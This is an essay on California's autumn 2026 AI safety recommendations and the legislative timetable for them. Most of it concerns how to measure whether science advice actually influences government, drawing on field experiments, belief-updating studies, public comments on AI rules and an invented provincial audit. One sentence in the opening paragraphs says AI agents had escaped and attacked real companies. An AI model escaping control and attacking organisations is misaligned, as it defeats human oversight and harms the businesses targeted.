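Newsom is widely expected to run for president in 2028, and he presented the recommendations during a visit to Washington. *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026), a Los Angeles Times column, described this as "not-so-subtly testing the presidential waters". Other Democrats with national ambitions were taking up AI at the same time. Critics can point out that he rejected audits and shutdown requirements in 2024, when large companies opposed them, and embraced them in 2026, when the public was alarmed.

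Newsom had a better reason than ambition to change his mind, since AI agents had by then escaped and attacked real companies. Both explanations fit the facts, and both may be true. Ambition doesn't make a 48-hour deadline a bad idea, but it does affect how the advice reaches other politicians. In both of his official announcements in autumn 2026, Newsom attacks Trump before describing the experts' work, which makes it harder for a Republican legislator to use the recommendations. The agency could help by sending the report to every legislator with a cover note that mentions neither Newsom nor Trump.

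### When the legislature returns on 7 December

The two-year session in which lawmakers passed SB 813 and AB 1405 ended on 30 November 2026, and all unfinished bills died. New members take their seats at noon on 7 December, choose their leaders and may begin introducing bills. Chris Micheli, a lobbyist who has long followed the legislature, expects them to meet for at most two hours, then go home until 4 January, when Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. In KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026), he calls a special session before then unlikely.

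None of the November recommendations will therefore be law when members arrive, although Newsom had wanted the legislature to act within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). On 1 December he said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations. He did not name them, but CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) notes that Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on pacing AI development and McNerney one on safety standards and mandatory evaluations. Newsom also plans an executive order in the week of 7 December so that agencies can start their administrative work early. Officials could draft forms and job descriptions under it, but they would need a new law before they could order a company to shut down a model.

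How soon a law takes effect depends on how the legislature passes it. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would apply from January 2028, long after the date that worries Wiblin. A bill passed in a special session needs only a simple majority, but it takes effect about three months after the session closes. Newsom has suggested that such laws would apply immediately, but only urgency measures do, and those need two-thirds of both houses. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats, so they could pass an urgency measure without Republican votes if nearly all of them agreed. Industry lobbyists would need to persuade only a few Democrats to hold out for weaker rules.

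Becerra has called the report "a starting point that I will build on". He promised to work quickly with the legislature on standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and shutdown authority, but did not list the cap on automated research. His first budget is due on 10 January. According to KALW's *What to expect in next week's new legislative session in Sacramento* (2026), the state has a persistent deficit, and Micheli expects the budget mainly to keep existing services running, with Becerra's own priorities appearing in the May revision. Unless the January budget funds staff to license evaluators and read incident reports, the agencies may have to wait until summer to start recruiting.

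## Getting advice used and checking whether it was

If California passes a law that makes AI companies report every loss of control over a model, it will have followed the advice of the four experts who advised the state in autumn 2026, so uptake would be high. But the advice's influence, meaning the difference it made to the decision, might be close to zero. Governor Newsom had proposed that change in his executive order five days before he named the experts, and lawmakers might have passed it anyway.

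People often mistake uptake for influence because uptake is easier to see. For example, SB 53 matches several of the first Californian panel's recommendations, but its sponsor had introduced the bill before the panel published its draft. People can also miss influence that leads to no visible uptake, such as when an adviser talks a minister out of a bad purchase.

Many advisers doubt that they have much influence. Nature (2024) sent a survey to about 6,000 people, most of them on the mailing list of an international network for government science advice, and almost 400 replied. Of those who answered the question, 78% said that science advisers lack influence in government, and 80% called their country's system of science advice poor or patchy. They blamed both sides. Eighty per cent thought policymakers understand too little science, and 73% thought researchers do not understand how policy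 works.

Only about one person in 15 replied, and dissatisfied people may have been more likely to reply. Insiders can describe the obstacles they meet every week, but they often don't learn what happened to their advice. Susan Michie, a psychologist who advised the UK government on behaviour during the pandemic, told Nature that her group got no feedback on whether its work was useful. Opinions about success can also be hard to interpret. Nearly 60% of respondents thought science had successfully entered their country's pandemic policy, yet a quarter of them also considered failures in science advice a major cause of excess deaths.

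Experiments give better evidence of influence, because researchers can compare officials who received advice with similar officials who did not. Few such experiments exist, and none of those described here tested advice on advanced AI.

### What changes a decision

In late 2016, Brazil's national confederation of municipalities held a convention for newly elected mayors. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues used it to test whether hearing about research changes what a government does (*How Research Affects Policy*, 2021). They invited a random 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. A Brazilian instructor described trials in which letters reminding people to pay their taxes had increased payments. She showed an example letter, avoided jargon and regression tables, and gave the mayors a printed summary.

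About 38% of the invited mayors attended the session. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers telephoned the town halls without knowing which mayors had been invited. Among municipalities whose mayors were not invited, 32% sent reminders. Attending the session raised the chance of sending them by about 10 percentage points.

That is a large effect for a 45-minute session, but it is uncertain. With a standard error of 5.3 points, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 21 points. It also applies only to mayors who attended, and the average effect across everyone invited is about four points. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that some mayors may have responded simply to hearing about the letters, and that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well.

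The experiment also shows how much counting the towns that follow advice can overstate its influence. If the mayors who attended would otherwise have behaved like the comparison group, about 42% of them sent reminders, but 32% would have done so anyway. The session's effect was then about 10 percentage points, and counting all 42% would make it look four times as large.

Governments can leave evidence unused even when they helped to produce it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 randomised trials that a team of behavioural scientists had run with 30 US cities between 2015 and 2019. Most of the trials tested the wording of a letter or email, such as one asking drivers to pay overdue fines. City staff had helped to design them and had dealt with legal and political objections in advance. Starting in March 2021, the researchers asked each department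 whether it had since used any of the wording it had tested, and in 73% of cases it had not.

Better results made little difference to whether cities adopted an idea. Cities adopted 30% of the ideas that had clearly worked, and 25% of those that had made no clear difference or had done harm. Whether the city was already sending a letter mattered far more. Cities kept the new wording after 14 of the 21 trials that had changed an existing letter, but went on sending the letter after only 6 of the 52 trials that had introduced a new one. The gap was 55 percentage points, while the specialists whom the researchers had asked to predict it expected 11.

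DellaVigna and colleagues blame organisational inertia. An office that already sends a letter only has to edit it, but a new letter needs someone to decide each time to send it, and staff to do so. The cities didn't choose at random which trials would use existing letters, so other differences may explain part of the gap, though it was just as wide between trials in the same city. Ignorance of the results seems a poor explanation, since 14 of the 15 staff members who recalled a result got it right. Asked what would help them adopt successful ideas, city employees ranked leaders making adoption a priority near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom. The cities gained only about a third of the improvement they would have had from adopting everything that worked.

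A letter or a single session also leaves officials with nobody to ask when a question comes up later. Crowley, Scott and colleagues tested a longer relationship in *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (2021), a trial with 96 offices in the US Congress and 226 researchers. Trained staff asked a randomly chosen group of offices what they needed to know about children and families, then put them in touch with researchers who could brief them, write short summaries or comment on a draft bill. The other offices received publicly available research material.

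In the next six months the offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, 108 of which referred to research. About 23% more of the matched offices than of the others introduced such a bill. Staff in the matched offices also valued research about 7% more as a way to understand an issue, but no more as a direct basis for policy.

A bill counted as referring to research if it called for a new study, so the trial shows that legislators mentioned research more, but not that research changed what their bills would do. The team that ran the matching also evaluated it. A later article, *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (Crowley and Scott, 2023), reports that federal bills on behavioural health were over three times as likely to become law if they cited scientific evidence. This doesn't show that the citations helped, because a bill with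 strong backing is more likely to pass, and its sponsor may also have more staff to look up studies.

Regional governments can copy the matching method. *Bridging Public Health Research and State-Level Policy* (Hoelscher, van den Berg and colleagues, 2024) describes a version for the Texas legislature, but the first evaluation covers the legislators' priorities and the researchers' knowledge at the start, too early to show any effect on laws.

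### How officials read a result

Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 2 percentage points, and a study then finds a rise of 6. She will probably settle on a figure in between:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study result − old estimate).

Here *k* is the weight she gives the study. If *k* is 0, she ignores the study; if *k* is 1, she accepts its result outright; and if *k* is 0.5, her new estimate is 4 points. She should give a precise study more weight than a vague one, and should not give a study extra weight because she likes the result.

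Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, tested how 400 people responded to new evidence, mostly at workshops and offices of two development banks. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid organisations. Each person estimated the effect of a school programme, saw hypothetical results that were randomly better or worse than the estimate and more or less precise, and then revised the estimate. On average, they gave more weight to results that were better than their estimates than to results that were worse, and they paid too little attention to precision. Vivalt and Coville calculate that after six studies, a person with these habits would think the programme about 9% more effective than the evidence justified, and the range that person considered plausible would be 31% too narrow.

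The result on good news is less certain of the two, because Hjort and colleagues looked for the same bias in a separate experiment with 764 Brazilian officials and did not find it. But they found that officials gave larger studies too little extra weight, which agrees with Vivalt and Coville's finding on precision. About a quarter of the Brazilian officials did not change their estimates. Both experiments measured beliefs within minutes, and an official with weeks to think and colleagues to consult might do better or worse.

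Advisers can help readers take account of a study's precision by showing its sample size. People in Vivalt and Coville's tests gave precision more weight when they saw how many people a study had included than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval, the range of plausible values that statisticians usually report. An adviser could therefore write "a trial with 60 pupils" next to the result and give the range as well.

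Officials also care where evidence comes from. In *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and KC (2024) asked policymakers to choose between programmes. The policymakers would accept a programme that raised enrolment by 5.4 percentage points less if a local expert recommended it, a difference larger than the entire effect of most programmes. They gave similar extra weight to studies from their own country. Nakajima (2021) found that education officials in US states and districts preferred large studies and studies from places like their own, but did not prefer experiments to weaker designs.

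This is a good reason to run a pilot in local schools before advising on an AI tutor. But a small, badly designed local pilot may persuade a minister more than a large, careful trial abroad, so advisers who run a pilot should make it good enough to justify the attention it will get.

### Advice that an official can act on

Organisational inertia probably affects advice on AI as much as advice on letters, since it comes from how offices work. A purchasing department that already has a standard contract can add a clause about AI, but it may never set up a new review board. The preference for local evidence probably applies to AI too. The 10-point effect in Brazil is a poor guide for advisers on AI, because reminder letters are cheap, well tested and have no powerful opponents. A rule on frontier AI has none of these advantages. Matching researchers with legislators may work for AI, but companies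 would compete for the same legislators' time, and many researchers have ties to those companies.

The experiments suggest that "the province should strengthen its oversight of AI in schools" is a weak recommendation, even if it is right. Nobody can tell who should do what by when. A better one might read:

> We recommend adding a sentence to clause 14 of the standard software contract that requires suppliers to give 30 days' notice before replacing their model. The head of purchasing can do this without new staff before the AI tutor's contract comes up for renewal on 1 May. In our pilot with 600 local pupils, weekly use fell by a fifth after the supplier changed the model without warning. The true fall could be anywhere from a tenth to a third. One of our five members would go further and ask for a right to cancel.

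This recommendation changes a document that the province already uses, names the person who can change it and gives the size of the pilot. If advice calls for something new, such as a team to test AI systems, it should also say who would run the team and which budget would pay for it. Otherwise the advice may go unused, as often happened with the American cities' new letters.

One version of a piece of advice may not suit every reader. Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022) sent US state legislators material on behavioural health and found that including economic evidence and local data affected engagement differently depending on the legislator's party (*Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*). Advisers who write to a whole legislature could first try two versions, which should contain the same findings, on a few members of each party.

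### Research in public comments on AI

Written comments are another way to give a government evidence. When a US federal agency plans a rule, it usually has to publish a proposal, let anyone comment and consider the comments before it decides. Agencies also ask for comments when they are only collecting information.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests about AI, leaving out form letters and submissions shorter than two pages. They used language models to identify the sources each comment cited. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

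About 42% of the citations to research were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review. Of the individual preprints cited, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed outlet. Preprints keep an agency up to date in a field where a published article may describe last year's models, but the agency's staff have to check the papers' quality themselves.

More than half of the commenters Tran and colleagues checked for self-citations had cited their own work at least once. Of these 779 commenters, 38 (5%) made 55% of all the self-citations. The 38 were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade groups, so an official cannot tell from the type of organisation which commenters cite themselves heavily. An official who sees the same finding in five comments should check whether all five cite one paper by one of the commenters.

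Tran and colleagues call civil society groups honest brokers because these groups cite many kinds of source, and they call businesses issue advocates. This uses Pielke's terms loosely, since a group can cite 50 varied sources in a comment and still argue for a single policy. More importantly, Tran and colleagues could not measure whether any citation affected an agency's decision, and many of the proposals have not led to a rule. A company that cites little research can still lobby officials or testify in Congress. Companies may therefore have more effect on the rule even if universities supply much of the research.

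Even an official reply is weak evidence of influence. Tran and colleagues summarise a 2026 study in which Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text of the rule. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, especially comments from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to protect their rules in court while keeping their freedom to decide. The law encourages this because it requires agencies to consider and respond to comments, as Levin (2025) explains.

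A change in the rule is better evidence that advice was used, but it still isn't proof. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, compared comments with individual obligations in 36 sets of rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency and found that most revisions were to obligations no commenter had addressed. Leahey, in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, also argues for comparing individual clauses instead of whole documents. If only a third of obligations survive, a group that picks three at random and asks the agency to drop them can expect two to be dropped even if nobody reads its comment, and it could then claim to have won two-thirds of what it asked for.

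### A procedure for checking

A regional government can check its advisers' influence in five steps:

1. List the recommendations. On the day the advice comes out, number each one, word it so that a stranger could tell whether the government has carried it out, and mark the most important. File copies of any existing plans on the same subjects.
2. Record the official reply. Give the government a deadline, such as 60 days, to accept, partly accept or reject each recommendation with a reason. Record silence as silence.
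3. Trace the text of decisions. Compare the law, budget or contract with the advice clause by clause, and also with the last draft from before the advice.
4. Ask what would have happened anyway. Look for the same measure in earlier plans, in national law and in similar regions that had no such advice.
5. Revisit after a fixed time. A year later, find out whether each measure is still in force, whether it works and whether changes in AI have made it pointless.

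The fourth step is the hardest, because nobody can observe the same region without its advisers. It helps to ask a few well-informed people, before the advice comes out, how likely the government is to adopt each measure without it. Afterwards everyone will remember the outcome as more obvious than it was. Adding up these probabilities gives the number of measures to expect without the advice, and so

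influence = measures adopted − measures expected anyway.

A region that advises its municipalities could also run an experiment like the one in Brazil, by sending the advice to a random half of them first and to the rest a year later. If a third of the municipalities would adopt the measure anyway, the region would need about 360 in each half to reliably detect a 10 percentage point rise in adoption. With only 20 in each half, it could reliably detect only a rise of about 40 points or more, so most regions will have to rely on documents and estimates.

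Someone other than the minister or the advisers should check whether advice was used, since both look better when more of it is reported as used. The region's audit office is a natural choice. An honest record also helps advisers, who can show it to a government looking for savings, as Congress was when it closed the Office of Technology Assessment.

### Eight recommendations out of ten

Imagine that a province's AI panel first meets in January 2027 and makes ten recommendations in June. By December the government has adopted eight of them, and the minister announces that the province has followed 80% of its experts' advice. The audit office then reviews the files.

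| Recommendations | Official reply | Text of the decision | What the earlier files show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three contract terms for AI suppliers | Accepted | All three, in September's new standard contract | In November 2026 the province agreed to adopt a national contract containing all three |
| Two safety checks in hospitals | Accepted | Both, in an order from October | A national law from 2026 already required both by the end of 2027 |
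| Three measures for schools, including teacher training | Accepted | All three, in December's budget | The education department had included and funded all three in its plans before the panel met |
| A trial of the AI tutor before the province renews its contract | Rejected as too slow | Nothing | No plan for a trial |
| Human review of automated decisions on benefits | No reply | Nothing | No plan for a review |

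The minister is right that the province adopted eight of the panel's ten recommendations. But all eight measures were already under way, so the panel had no influence on the decisions to adopt them. The government turned down or ignored the other two, which were the only ones that would have changed anything.

The audit office should test this conclusion before publishing it, because a plan can still fail. Suppose the finance minister had wanted to cut the three school measures, and officials asked in May had given each a one in three chance of surviving. Without the panel, the province could then have expected to adopt three contract terms, two hospital checks and one school measure. That is six of the eight measures, so the panel would deserve credit for about two. This estimate is rough, but the minutes of the budget meetings might show whether anyone used the panel's report to defend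 the school measures.

Suppose the province also has a panel on water and adopted three of its ten recommendations, and none of those three had been in anyone's plans. The panel's uptake is 30%, but it changed three decisions. A finance minister who ranked the panels by uptake would close the water panel, which was the more useful of the two. The AI panel's members would also learn that the easiest way to keep their posts is to recommend whatever the government already intends to do.

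Influence is also a flawed measure, because governments can follow bad advice. A panel that persuaded the province to buy a useless tutor would score well unless someone checked the classrooms. When the audit office returns in December 2028, it finds that one of the hospital checks has lapsed, which reduces uptake to seven out of ten. The province has also renewed the tutor's contract for €2 million without a trial, though only a quarter of pupils still use it. The trial, which the government rejected as too slow, may have been the panel's most valuable recommendation, and the province can still run it before the next renewal.
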